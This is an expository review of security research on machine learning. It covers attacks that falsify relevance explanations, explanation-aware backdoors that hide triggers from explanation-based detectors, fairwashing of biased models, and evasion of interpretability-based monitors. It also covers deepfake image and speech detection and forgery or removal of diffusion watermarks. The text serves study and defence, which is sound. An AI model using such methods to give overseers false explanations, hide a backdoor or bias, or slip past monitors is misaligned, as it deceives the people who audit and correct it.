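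A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. LIME sets randomly chosen features to zero, records the network's output for each variant, and fits a linear model to the results. The toy app's four variants, (4, 1), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 0), score 5, −7, 9 and −3, from which LIME recovers the weights 3 and −4. SHAP works similarly but weights the variants so that the result follows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. LEMNA, designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models. All three are black-box methods, whereas gradients and LRP need access to the network's weights.

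### What an analyst needs when a detector raises an alarm

An analyst has to decide whether an alarm is justified and find out what the program does. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues assumed that an expert typically looks at the ten most relevant features. All of them worked in Braunschweig except Christian Wressnegger, who had already moved to Karlsruhe. For one sample of the GoldDream malware, the explanation method LRP marked 14 instructions as clearly relevant, while another method, LEMNA, marked 2,048. LRP's selection included code from the function that intercepts text messages and phone calls, so an analyst would know where to start reading.

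The explanation should show what the network used, even if that differs from what a person would consider important. One program in the study copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. LIME highlighted the copy command, as a programmer might, and counted an earlier command that fills the source text as evidence against a flaw. Integrated gradients highlighted that earlier command as evidence for one. A plausible explanation can therefore be wrong about the network, and the researchers needed measurable criteria:

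| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | Removing the most relevant features quickly lowers the score of the predicted class |
| Descriptive sparsity | Most features receive a relevance near zero |
| Completeness | The method produces a usable explanation for every possible input |
| Stability | Repeated runs produce the same top features |
| Efficiency | The calculation does not hold up the analyst's work |
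| Robustness | An attacker cannot separate the explanation from the prediction |

### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published systems. Drebin+ feeds Drebin's features into a neural network, and Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features. DAMD reads the raw bytecode of Android apps, which can contain more than 500,000 instructions each. VulDeePecker searches 50-token pieces of C and C++ code for vulnerabilities.

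To measure descriptive accuracy, the researchers removed the top features one at a time and recorded the predicted class's remaining score. The second column of the table summarises this score over the whole procedure. All values are averages over the four systems.

| Method | Remaining score (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per explanation |
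|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.89 | 100% | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | 35% | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 29% | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.76 | 28% | 4.8 |

(The paper's own summary gives 0.05 seconds for LRP, which is the sum of the four times and not their average.)

Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them for security. LIME matched their accuracy only on VulDeePecker. The black-box methods use random variants of the input, so their results change from run to run. On DAMD, the top 50 features from two runs overlapped by less than 5%.

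The random variants also make these methods incomplete. LIME and similar methods work only if some of the variants fall into the other class. Removing features from malware often makes it look harmless, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. In Drebin+, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their variants classified as malicious. For one of the remaining harmless apps, SHAP returned only zeros. These methods may therefore be unable to show an analyst why a detector let an app through.

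Someone without access to the weights can train a substitute network on the system's predictions and apply LRP to the substitute. The substitute's top ten features agreed with those of the original network in about 70% of cases for Drebin+ and 55% for Mimicus+. The explanations also revealed spurious correlations in all four data sets.

No method met the last criterion. Warnecke and colleagues judged this from published attacks and did not run their own. They pointed out that most of these attacks make tiny changes to pixels, while a feature in Drebin+ is either present or absent. Applying the attacks directly to bytecode or source code would probably break the program.

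### Changing the input but not the prediction

One of these attacks came from TU Berlin's machine learning group, which is separate from Rieck's. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered pictures to change the explanation but not the prediction. In one example, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another, the relevance scores spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

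The white-box attacker looks for an altered picture x_adv that minimises

L = ‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖².

Here h computes the explanation, hᵗ is the explanation the attacker wants, and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the output where it was, and γ sets the balance between them. The attacker starts from the original picture and follows the gradient for a few thousand steps.

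This requires the gradient of the explanation, which is often itself a gradient. Most networks use the activation function ReLU, max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces and has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere. During the search, the attack therefore replaces it with a smooth approximation,

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)),

which comes closer to ReLU as β grows. The researchers then tested the finished picture on the original network.

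The experiments used 100 randomly chosen pictures for each of six explanation methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and LRP. The changes to the pictures were hard to see, but they produced explanations that closely resembled the targets. The network's classifications stayed the same for all the pictures, and its outputs hardly changed. Three other types of network gave comparable results.

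The cause is the curvature of the surface formed by inputs with the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface curves sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the score. If the inputs with the same score form a circle with a radius of 10, a step of 0.1 along it turns the gradient by about half a degree. If the radius is 0.1, the same step turns it by 57 degrees. The toy detector is immune to this because its lines of equal score are straight.

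For networks with softplus, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the direction of the gradient can change between two points p and p₀ on the surface by at most

|λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀),

where λ_max is the strongest curvature, d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. ReLU networks have sharp kinks, which correspond to a very large β.

The bound suggests a defence called β-smoothing, which leaves the network unchanged for predictions but computes explanations with softplus and a β of about 1. This restored the original explanations of manipulated pictures. An adaptive attack on the smoothed method was much less successful than an attack on the ordinary one, but the defence does not rule out manipulation. The smoothed explanation also describes a slightly different network from the one that made the decision.

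### Training a model to give false explanations

An attacker who changes inputs has to calculate each change separately. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger of KIT in Karlsruhe manipulate the model instead, so that a trigger falsifies the explanation of any input. They assume that the attacker controls the training. The attacker could be a company that trains models for others, or an intruder who swaps the model on the victim's system.

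The attacker takes a finished model and continues its training on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures with the trigger. For each picture x, the training minimises

L = (1 − λ) · L_CE(x, y) + λ · dsim(h(x), r_x).

L_CE is the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from the label y. The function dsim measures how far the model's explanation h(x) is from a prescribed explanation r_x, and λ sets the weight of this second goal. Ordinary pictures keep their correct label and the explanation that the unmodified model gave. The attacker's choice for the triggered pictures determines the type of attack:

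| Attack | Label of triggered pictures | Prescribed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling | Correct class | A fixed pattern, such as a square |
| Red herring | Attacker's class | A misleading or meaningless pattern |
| Full disguise | Attacker's class | The original explanation of the same picture without the trigger |

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a trigger that covered 1.6% of the picture. The unmodified network had an accuracy of 91.9%. After the red-herring attack, accuracy on ordinary pictures was still between 91% and 92%, and the network assigned at least 99.4% of triggered pictures to the attacker's class. The false explanations were most convincing for LRP and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions using the activations of a late layer. Plain gradients produce scattered points, which were harder to turn into large highlighted areas.

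Full disguise targets defences that use explanations to find triggers. One of them, SentiNet, cuts out the region that Grad-CAM marks as most relevant and pastes it onto clean pictures. If their predicted class changes, the region probably contains a trigger. The team's 2022 preprint, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, reports that a classifier using SentiNet's measurements correctly labelled at least 97% of pictures as triggered or clean when the backdoor was ordinary. With the disguised backdoor, the highlighted region almost never contained the trigger, so the classifier labelled at most 66% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

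The preprint also describes an attack on a neural network that uses Drebin's features. A malicious app with an unaltered explanation would still arouse suspicion, so the researchers used a red herring. Their trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. The network classified all malware with the trigger as harmless, and the ten features ranked as most relevant in the explanations were almost exactly the harmless ones the attacker had chosen.

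This backdoor affected the detector's ordinary performance. The F₁ score barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67, but precision fell from 66% to 57% and the detection rate rose from 70% to 81%. The preprint describes the altered model as leaning towards harmless verdicts, but these figures indicate that it raised more alarms. An operator who tracked false alarms might notice the increase.

### Why correct predictions do not guarantee honest explanations

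A model can give the right answer for every real input and still have a misleading gradient. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) derives this from the fact that real data fill only a small part of the input space, so whoever trains the model can shape its score freely everywhere else.

Suppose the toy detector has a third feature v₃, the number of phone numbers in the app, and that in every real app it equals the number of message calls. The attacker replaces the score with

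g′ = g + 3(v₃ − v₁) = 3v₃ − 4v₂ − 3.

Every real app keeps its score, but the gradient for message calls is now zero. The same trick could hide a credit model's reliance on sex, provided other features reveal the applicant's sex.

Black-box explainers are more directly exposed to this weakness because they query the model with artificial variants of an input. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, in which the attacker trains a classifier to tell these variants from real inputs. Real inputs go to a biased model and variants go to a harmless-looking one, so the explanation describes the harmless-looking model, which makes none of the real decisions. Warnecke and colleagues expected the attack to work on LEMNA too.

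The attacker in such cases can be the system's operator, who wants to hide a bias. In *SoK*, a systematic overview of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) describe another method, in which the operator trains several unbiased substitute models. For each decision, the operator presents the explanation of whichever substitute best matches the biased model's prediction. The person affected sees only one decision and one explanation. According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), experiments indicate that users would need impractically many queries to detect such manipulation.

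### Defences and what robustness should mean

In the Karlsruhe experiments, a backdoor that manipulated the explanations from one method usually did not manipulate those from other methods. Noppel and colleagues therefore suggested comparing several methods. But Warnecke and colleagues had found that the top features of different methods also differ considerably on unmanipulated models, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of an attack. An attacker could also target several methods in the training objective, which the Karlsruhe team left for later work. The backdoors changed the network's weights more than ordinary backdoors did, but an operator can measure this only with a clean copy of the model.

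*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence against these backdoors that uses batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals with averages stored during training. Noppel and Wressnegger still described defences against attacks on explanations as scarce compared with those against attacks on predictions.

They also found that researchers use the word "robust" for different properties. One common definition requires similar explanations for similar inputs with the same predicted class:

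if d(x, x̃) ≤ δ and both inputs have the same class, then d(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ ε.

The definition includes the condition on the class because the reasons for calling a picture a cat should differ from the reasons for calling it a dog. This condition also excludes red herrings and full disguise, which change the class. Dropping it would not help against full disguise, because the attacker wants the explanation to stay the same. A guarantee that explanations change little therefore protects against the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues but not against every attack on explanations.

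### Attacks on mechanistic interpretability

Relevance explanations assign scores to the input, while mechanistic interpretability looks for circuits, groups of connected components inside a model that together perform a task. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by checking whether it behaves like the full model on its own. Niels uit de Bos's *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) did this for three known circuits in language models, looking for inputs on which they fail. Two of the three failed to match the full model even on harmless inputs. If researchers can mistake an incomplete circuit for the real mechanism by accident, an attacker may be able to encourage this mistake.

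*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines replacement networks, which are more readable and stand in for the original network during analysis. The paper describes them as fragile and acknowledges that its findings could in principle help someone produce misleading interpretations. It says publication is clearly beneficial because the same findings help practitioners certify when they can trust an interpretation. The proofs are in a form that the program Lean can check.

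Accurate interpretations carry a different risk. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that publishing an analysis of the circuit a model uses to refuse dangerous requests could help attackers write requests that do not activate it. Attackers who knew which internal features a monitor tracks could evade it in the same way. The survey advises researchers to work with a model's developers before publishing such details, but does not consider the risk a reason to restrict interpretability research in general.

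AMIRA, a project that Rieck's group will begin in 2027, is meant to study such attacks systematically. According to the Machine Learning and Security research group, it will cover manipulated inputs and manipulated models, both of which attackers have already used against relevance explanations. It also aims to develop ways to detect fabricated circuits and make models harder to manipulate. One open question for the project is whether an attacker can plant a convincing false circuit in a large model.

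## Detecting generated images and speech

Attackers can also use neural networks as tools, for example to fake a photograph of an event or a recording of someone's voice. In one early case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and took $243,000 from a British company. Since 2020, researchers in Bochum have studied how to recognise these fakes, mostly by looking for unnoticed traces left by the generation process.

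### Upsampling leaves a regular pattern

In 2020, the most convincing fake pictures came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN pairs a generator network, which produces pictures, with a discriminator network, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into a full picture, typically by doubling the picture's width and height several times. Each doubling requires filling in missing pixels, a step known as upsampling.

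The simplest way to double an image's size is to copy the nearest pixel. This turns the row 10, 20, 30, 40 into 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40. The result equals a smooth row (7.5, 12.5, 17.5 and so on) plus an error that alternates between +2.5 and −2.5, the fastest variation a row of pixels can contain. After the next doubling, this error repeats every four pixels, so several doublings leave patterns at several regular spacings. Image-scaling attacks exploit the reverse effect, in which shrinking a picture turns fast variations into slow ones.

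Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, made these patterns visible with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. For a row of N pixels with brightness values I, it calculates one number for each frequency k:

D(k) = w(k) · Σ I(x) · cos[(π/N) · (x + ½) · k], summed over pixels x from 0 to N − 1.

Here w(k) is a fixed scaling factor. The further D(k) is from zero, the more the wave with frequency k contributes to the row. At the highest frequency (k = 3), the sum is 5.4 for the copied pixels 10, 10, 20, 20, but only −1.1 for the smooth row 7.5, 12.5, 17.5, 22.5. To transform a whole picture, the researchers apply the DCT first to the columns and then to the rows.

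In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so low frequencies dominate, and power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. Frank and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 pictures at a time to reduce the influence of each picture's content. Faces generated by StyleGAN had a grid of peaks and too much power at high frequencies, unlike the photographs used to train it. Dog pictures from four generators (BigGAN, ProGAN, SN-DCGAN and StyleGAN) also had conspicuous patterns, which were weakest for StyleGAN.

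The researchers tested whether upsampling was the cause by training StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms with three upsampling methods. The bilinear method smooths the copied pixels by averaging each with its neighbours, and the binomial method averages over a wider area. They then used a simple linear classifier to separate generated pictures from real ones, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

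| Upsampling method | Accuracy with pixels | Accuracy with DCT values |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75% | 98% |
| Bilinear | 62% | 86% |
| Binomial | 53% | 84% |

More smoothing made detection harder but did not remove the traces, and a small neural network still classified all the test pictures correctly. On StyleGAN's larger face pictures, which require more doublings, even the linear classifier reached 100% accuracy using DCT values, compared with 76% using pixels.

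### Compression, cropping and noise

In another experiment, Frank and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify pictures as real or generated by one of four GANs. Using DCT values, it correctly classified 99.6% of bedroom pictures and 99.1% of face pictures. It did almost as well using pixels, but when it was trained on a fifth of the data, its accuracy on bedrooms fell to 85.8% with pixels, compared with 99.1% with DCT values.

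Pictures on the internet have usually been processed, so the researchers altered about half of the bedroom pictures at random and tested the network again, with and without altered pictures in the training data.

| Alteration | Trained on unaltered pictures | Trained with altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | 61% | 94% |
| Cropping | 84% | 99% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 95% |
| Random noise | 49% | 90% |
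| Combination of all four | 68% | 92% |

These figures overstate the detector's accuracy on altered pictures because they include the unaltered half. If the network did as well on that half as before, the first column implies that it correctly classified about 67% of the cropped pictures, 44% of the compressed ones and almost none of the noisy ones. Training with altered pictures restored most of the lost accuracy, but the operator has to know which alterations to expect. An attacker can also calculate a perturbation to fool the detector, and Carlini and Farid evaded this one with such adversarial examples in the same year.

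According to *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), later research found that a small change to a GAN's upsampling layer is enough to remove the traces that Frank and colleagues' method relies on. They had expected the method to remain usable because every GAN has to produce many pixels from a few numbers.

### WaveFake and generated speech

Speech generators often use two networks. The first turns text into a spectrogram, a record of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The second, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. Frank and Schönherr (2021) published *WaveFake*, a collection of 117,985 generated clips, about 196 hours of sound, for testing detectors of fake speech.

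Most of the clips are copies of real recordings. The researchers took 13,100 clips of a woman reading English books, calculated their spectrograms and used vocoders to turn these back into sound. The vocoders included several versions of MelGAN, as well as HiFi-GAN, Parallel WaveGAN and WaveGlow. Because each of these copies has the same words as a real clip, differences between the two come from the vocoder. The collection also contains copies of Japanese recordings by another speaker, and new English sentences generated from text.

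The copies differed from the originals mainly at high frequencies, although listeners generally couldn't hear this. The choice of features therefore matters. Many speech systems use the Mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700).

On the Mel scale, the range from 0 to 1,000 hertz covers 1,000 units, while the range from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz covers only 138. Features based on this scale therefore capture little detail at high frequencies, where the vocoders leave most of their traces. Features with evenly spaced frequencies always worked better in the experiments.

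Frank and Schönherr compared two detectors. The first is a statistical method, which describes the features of real and generated speech with one Gaussian mixture model each. It then calculates which model fits a new clip better:

Λ(X) = log p(X | real) − log p(X | generated).

The second detector, RawNet2, is a neural network that works directly on the sound. The researchers measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags. A perfect detector has a rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

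RawNet2 did very well on the vocoder it was trained on but often failed on others. When trained on HiFi-GAN, it had an error rate of 2% on new HiFi-GAN clips but 44% on clips from the larger version of MelGAN. The statistical detector had rates of 3% and 19% in the same test. When trained on MelGAN, RawNet2 had an error rate of 0.1% on MelGAN clips and 53% on HiFi-GAN clips, which is no better than guessing.

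Training on all vocoders but one improved the detectors' accuracy. Depending on which vocoder the researchers left out, the average error rate over all test sets was between 6% and 9% for the statistical detector and between 4% and 24% for RawNet2. The best version of RawNet2 was more accurate than the statistical detector, but RawNet2's results varied much more, and some versions got almost all of the Japanese clips wrong.

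In simulated phone calls, the error rate of the statistical detector was at most 0.3%, while RawNet2's rose sharply. The researchers considered the first result encouraging, but a detector that does better on poorer recordings may be reacting to the simulation instead of the vocoder. The researchers did not test the kind of adversarial noise that misleads speech recognisers, and all the error rates are for vocoders available in 2021.

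### What changed with diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in many image generators. During training, they learn to remove noise from pictures. A training picture x₀ becomes a noisy picture

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε,

where ε is random noise and a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. At a = 0.25, for example, the pixel values of the picture count half as much as before, and the noise has a weight of 0.87. The network learns to estimate ε. To generate a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

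In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022), Ricker, Damm and colleagues tested existing detectors on bedroom images from five GANs and five diffusion models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best detector caught 99.7% of the GAN images but only 25.7% of the diffusion images. The same detector caught about 3% of images from the popular generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Midjourney 5.

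Ricker and colleagues then retrained one of the detectors. It recognised pictures almost perfectly from any diffusion model included in its training. When trained on all five GANs, it detected 26% of the diffusion pictures, and when trained on all five diffusion models, it detected 94% of the GAN pictures. They concluded that GANs leave conspicuous traces, which keep a detector from learning the subtler traces that both types of generator share.

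The frequency spectra support this explanation. All the GANs produced strong artifacts, mostly in a regular grid, while four of the diffusion models produced almost none. Only the latent diffusion model (LDM), on which Stable Diffusion is based, also produced a grid. It removes noise from a small, compressed version of the picture, and a decoder then enlarges the result. Ricker and colleagues suspected that the decoder, which was trained against a discriminator as in a GAN, caused the grid.

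All the diffusion models also produced too little power at the highest frequencies. Fine detail appears in the last denoising steps, which are the hardest to learn. The usual training method gives every step the same importance, which improves the pictures' overall appearance but worsens their fine detail. In one model, the spectrum was closest to that of real photographs about ten steps before the end, when the picture still contained visible noise. The remaining steps removed the noise but also too much of the detail.

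### Detection by reconstruction

Another way to detect pictures from a latent diffusion model is to use its autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that compresses a picture and a decoder D that restores it. Every picture from the model has passed through the decoder, so the autoencoder should reproduce it well. A photograph contains details that the decoder cannot reproduce exactly.

Suppose a simple decoder can only produce brightness values that are multiples of 10. It can exactly reproduce a row of pixels from a generated image with the values 10, 20, 40. A row from a photograph with the values 13, 20, 38 also becomes 10, 20, 40, with errors of 3, 0 and 2.

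Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, turned this idea into a detector that needs no training. It calculates the reconstruction error

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

for several autoencoders and takes the smallest value. If this is below a threshold, the detector classifies the picture as generated. The distance d compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures, which worked better than comparing pixels.

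The test set contained 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 pictures from each of seven models, all versions of Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky or Midjourney. At a false-positive rate of 5%, AEROBLADE detected between 96% and nearly 100% of the generated pictures, depending on the model. Midjourney's autoencoder is not public, but the one from Stable Diffusion 2 reconstructed Midjourney's pictures well enough for AEROBLADE to detect about 99% of them. A detector that other researchers had trained on 400,000 pictures did slightly better and was more robust to compression, blurring and noise.

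DIRE, a published method that reconstructs pictures with the whole diffusion process, detected none of the generated pictures at this false-positive rate. The researchers suspected that its developers had saved the data from real pictures with JPEG compression and the data from generated ones without. If so, DIRE would have learned to recognise the file format, which no longer distinguishes real pictures from generated ones when all the data are uncompressed.

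AEROBLADE depends on a suitable autoencoder. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, its average precision (a summary of detection performance over all thresholds) was 0.99 with the matching autoencoder but 0.55 with Kandinsky's, and random guessing gives 0.5. Images from a new generator with a private and unusual autoencoder could therefore escape detection. Simple pictures such as logos are also difficult to classify, because the autoencoder reproduces them well even if they are real.

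*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) describes "laundered" photographs, which are real photographs that someone has passed through a generator's autoencoder. They look almost unchanged but acquire traces similar to those of generated images. AEROBLADE would probably classify them as generated because they come from the autoencoder's decoder, and an attacker could use this to discredit a genuine photograph.

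### Frequency traces in current generators

Recent papers disagree about how much of the frequency pattern remains. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* reports strong peaks in the average spectra of all the generators in a recent collection, with different spacing for each. *From Detection to Localization* (2026) describes the peaks as weak or absent in diffusion generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, and concludes that detectors relying only on frequencies transfer poorly between generators. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) takes a middle position, reporting that Stable Diffusion leaves clear spots in the spectrum and the older ProGAN leaves stripes.

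Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Averaging over many pictures can reveal a pattern that is too weak to identify in any one of them. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) lists JPEG compression, blurring and resizing as common operations that can remove such traces. Pictures from at least some current generators thus still contain traces, but the absence of traces does not show that a picture is real.

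Newer detectors also use other parts of the spectrum. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that diffusion models leave traces at low and medium frequencies. Its detector, built on a large general-purpose image model, withstood common alterations and even laundering, so it probably does not depend mainly on peaks. Other methods learn what the spectra of real photographs look like instead of memorising individual generators. One, SPAI, works across 13 generators, according to *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*.

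### Tests on pictures from the internet

*Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) introduced a test set of 10,000 real and generated pictures from four social media platforms. According to the paper, most detectors perform very well on standard benchmarks, but their performance can drop sharply on content from the internet. One reason is that many detectors work with pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, while shared pictures can have several million pixels.

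*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) focuses on fakes that circulated as evidence for claims about public events. The researchers searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media, and reviewers checked the evidence for each picture. The October 2026 collection contains 600 generated or edited pictures and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. Each of the ten image detectors tested did worse on it than its average on eight other benchmarks. For 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the detectors classified them as real, so consulting several detectors would often not have helped.

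Many fakes circulate as screenshots of posts. Cropping them to just the picture helped most of the image detectors find more fakes, but most general-purpose models that process both text and images found fewer, perhaps because they lost useful context. Small edits were especially hard to detect, and most detectors missed them even when they had correctly recognised the original photograph as real.

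Platforms may do better with detectors trained on their own data. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that a platform applied to all posts with more than 500 views. In the developers' own test on Chameleon, a public collection of very realistic pictures, the detector was 86% accurate, more than 20 percentage points above ten earlier methods. Their trial on the platform measured whether users viewed more posts, not how many fakes the detector missed or how many genuine pictures it flagged.

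### How well people recognise generated media

In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can recognize generated pictures and recordings. They surveyed 3,002 people in the USA, Germany and China between June and September 2022, using quotas meant to represent each country's population. After they removed unusually fast or slow participants and those who gave every item the same rating, 2,609 remained.

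Each participant judged only one type of media, half of it real and half generated. The pictures were portraits, some generated by StyleGAN2. The recordings were short spoken passages, and the texts were news articles, some written by GPT-3. The table shows the average accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Country | Speech | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 50.6% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
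| Germany | 59.2% | 45.9% | 54.5% |
| China | 51.7% | 49.9% | 52.5% |

Participants tended to consider both real and generated media real. Americans rated 78% of the generated faces and 74% of the real ones as human. Germans did best on speech, possibly because the German recordings were of lower quality. Frank and colleagues thought the German recordings sounded more robotic than the others.

The generated faces came from a collection whose creators had excluded pictures with obvious errors, as a careful forger would. Participants saw the faces without a caption or source, whereas in real life people can check who published a picture and whether other evidence supports it. The survey therefore shows that people cannot rely on appearance alone, but it does not measure how often they would believe a false story. Its generators, such as StyleGAN2 and GPT-3, were also older than the survey,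 and newer ones may be harder to recognise.

### Watermarks that are part of the picture

If neither people nor detectors can reliably recognise a generated picture, the company that generates it can mark it. A semantic watermark does this by changing the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The user gets a slightly different picture, perhaps with objects in other positions, that still fits the request. To check a picture, the company runs the generation process backwards to estimate the original noise, then looks for the watermark in it.

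Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum attacked two such methods. Tree-Ring puts circular patterns into the frequency domain of the noise and shows only that the company's model generated the picture. Gaussian Shading encodes an encrypted message that can also identify the user. In its standard form, each bit determines the sign of a noise value, so the bits 1, 0, 1 could produce either the values 0.8, −1.3 and 0.2 or the values 0.1, −0.4 and 1.7.

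Both methods assume that an attacker cannot estimate the noise without the company's model. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can often estimate it well enough with another model. The attack needs only one watermarked picture and a suitable public diffusion model.

In the first attack, imprinting, the attacker transfers the watermark to an existing picture, such as a photograph of the moon landing. The attacker uses the public model to estimate the noise z_w of the watermarked picture, and then looks for a change δ to the photograph's compressed version z_c that minimises

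L(δ) = ‖I(z_c + δ) − z_w‖,

where I is the public model's generation process run backwards. The finished photograph looks similar to the original, but the company's check finds the watermark and may attribute the photograph to an innocent user. The second attack, reprompting, is simpler. The attacker takes the estimated noise z_w and generates a new picture from it with a harmful request.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the attacker's model and four other models as targets. The table shows how often the company's check accepted the forgery. The imprinting figures are for 100 pictures after 150 optimisation steps. For reprompting, the attacker had nine attempts per picture with Gaussian Shading and three with Tree-Ring, and one success was enough.

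| Target model | Gaussian Shading, imprinting | Gaussian Shading, reprompting | Tree-Ring, imprinting | Tree-Ring, reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, adapted to anime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 100% | 84% | 99% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 88% | 23% | 35% |

The attacks worked best when the two models had similar autoencoders. On FLUX.1, which differs most from the attacker's model, a single reprompting attempt succeeded in 66% of cases against Gaussian Shading and 13% against Tree-Ring. Even these rates could discredit a watermark as evidence, because Gaussian Shading should mistakenly accept only one in a million unmarked pictures, and Tree-Ring only 1%.

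Imprinting also damages the picture somewhat, especially small faces and text. The attacker can protect these areas by excluding them from the changes and pasting the original pixels back at the end.

The same method that makes a real photograph look generated can also remove the watermark from a generated picture if the attacker aims for the opposite noise, −z_w. After 150 steps, the check found Gaussian Shading in none of the pictures and Tree-Ring in at most 14%.

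A stricter detection threshold would not solve the problem. Ordinary processing, such as compression and added noise, weakens watermarks, but a detector must still recognize them. In the experiments, forged watermarks were often as strong as genuine ones after such processing, so any threshold that excluded the forgeries would also have rejected genuine watermarks. Müller and colleagues concluded that the watermarks themselves need fundamental improvements.

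Two papers from 2026 respond to these attacks. *SemBind* proposes tying the watermark to the content of the picture, so that a watermark copied from a picture of a cat would not be valid on one of the moon landing. This addresses forgery but would not by itself prevent removal of the watermark. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* argues that an attacker without the company's model must introduce some minimum distortion, which limits what black-box forgery can achieve. Despite this limit, the Bochum researchers forged both watermarks they tested.

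## Ten pitfalls of machine learning in security research

If Ricker and colleagues were right, DIRE distinguished pictures by their file format, and its developers had not noticed. An ordinary test cannot reveal this mistake, because the real and generated pictures in the test set also differ in format.

Similar mistakes are common in security research. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) described ten such pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for them in 30 published papers and measured the effect of several in experiments. Most of the pitfalls make a system look better in a paper than it would be in use. The eight authors included developers of both Drebin and TESSERACT. They put a first version online in October 2020, and, according to BIFOLD, the final paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2022 USENIX Security Symposium.

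### Collecting data and training the model

Sampling bias occurs when the collected data do not adequately represent the real problem. Researchers who study Android malware, for example, have few public sources of apps and often combine several. The harmless and malicious apps may then differ in more than their behaviour. Arp and colleagues recommend building several data sets, each a different estimate of reality, and analysing them separately. Researchers should also describe the limits of their data and avoid mixing incompatible sources.

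Label inaccuracy means the labels are wrong or unstable. Virus scanners, for instance, disagree about some apps and change their verdicts over time. Researchers can check a random sample by hand, wait until the verdicts settle, or clean the training labels. In an experiment with the Drebin data, Arp and colleagues swapped 9.7% of the training labels. A published cleaning method found 84% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.2% of the correct ones. Uncertain samples have to stay in the test data, however, because removing them would make the test unrealistically easy.

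Data snooping means that training benefits from information that would not be available in practice. It can happen in code attribution if researchers calculate the TF-IDF weights from all programs, including the test set. Another form is mixing old and new malware, the error that TESSERACT measured. A third is discarding apps that too few scanners recognise, since nobody can filter real inputs this way. The remedy is to set the test data aside early, leave them untouched until the final evaluation, and train only on data that are older than the test data. This is not enough for well-known data sets, because researchers already know from earlier papers what works on them. Arp and colleagues therefore advise adding experiments on newer data.

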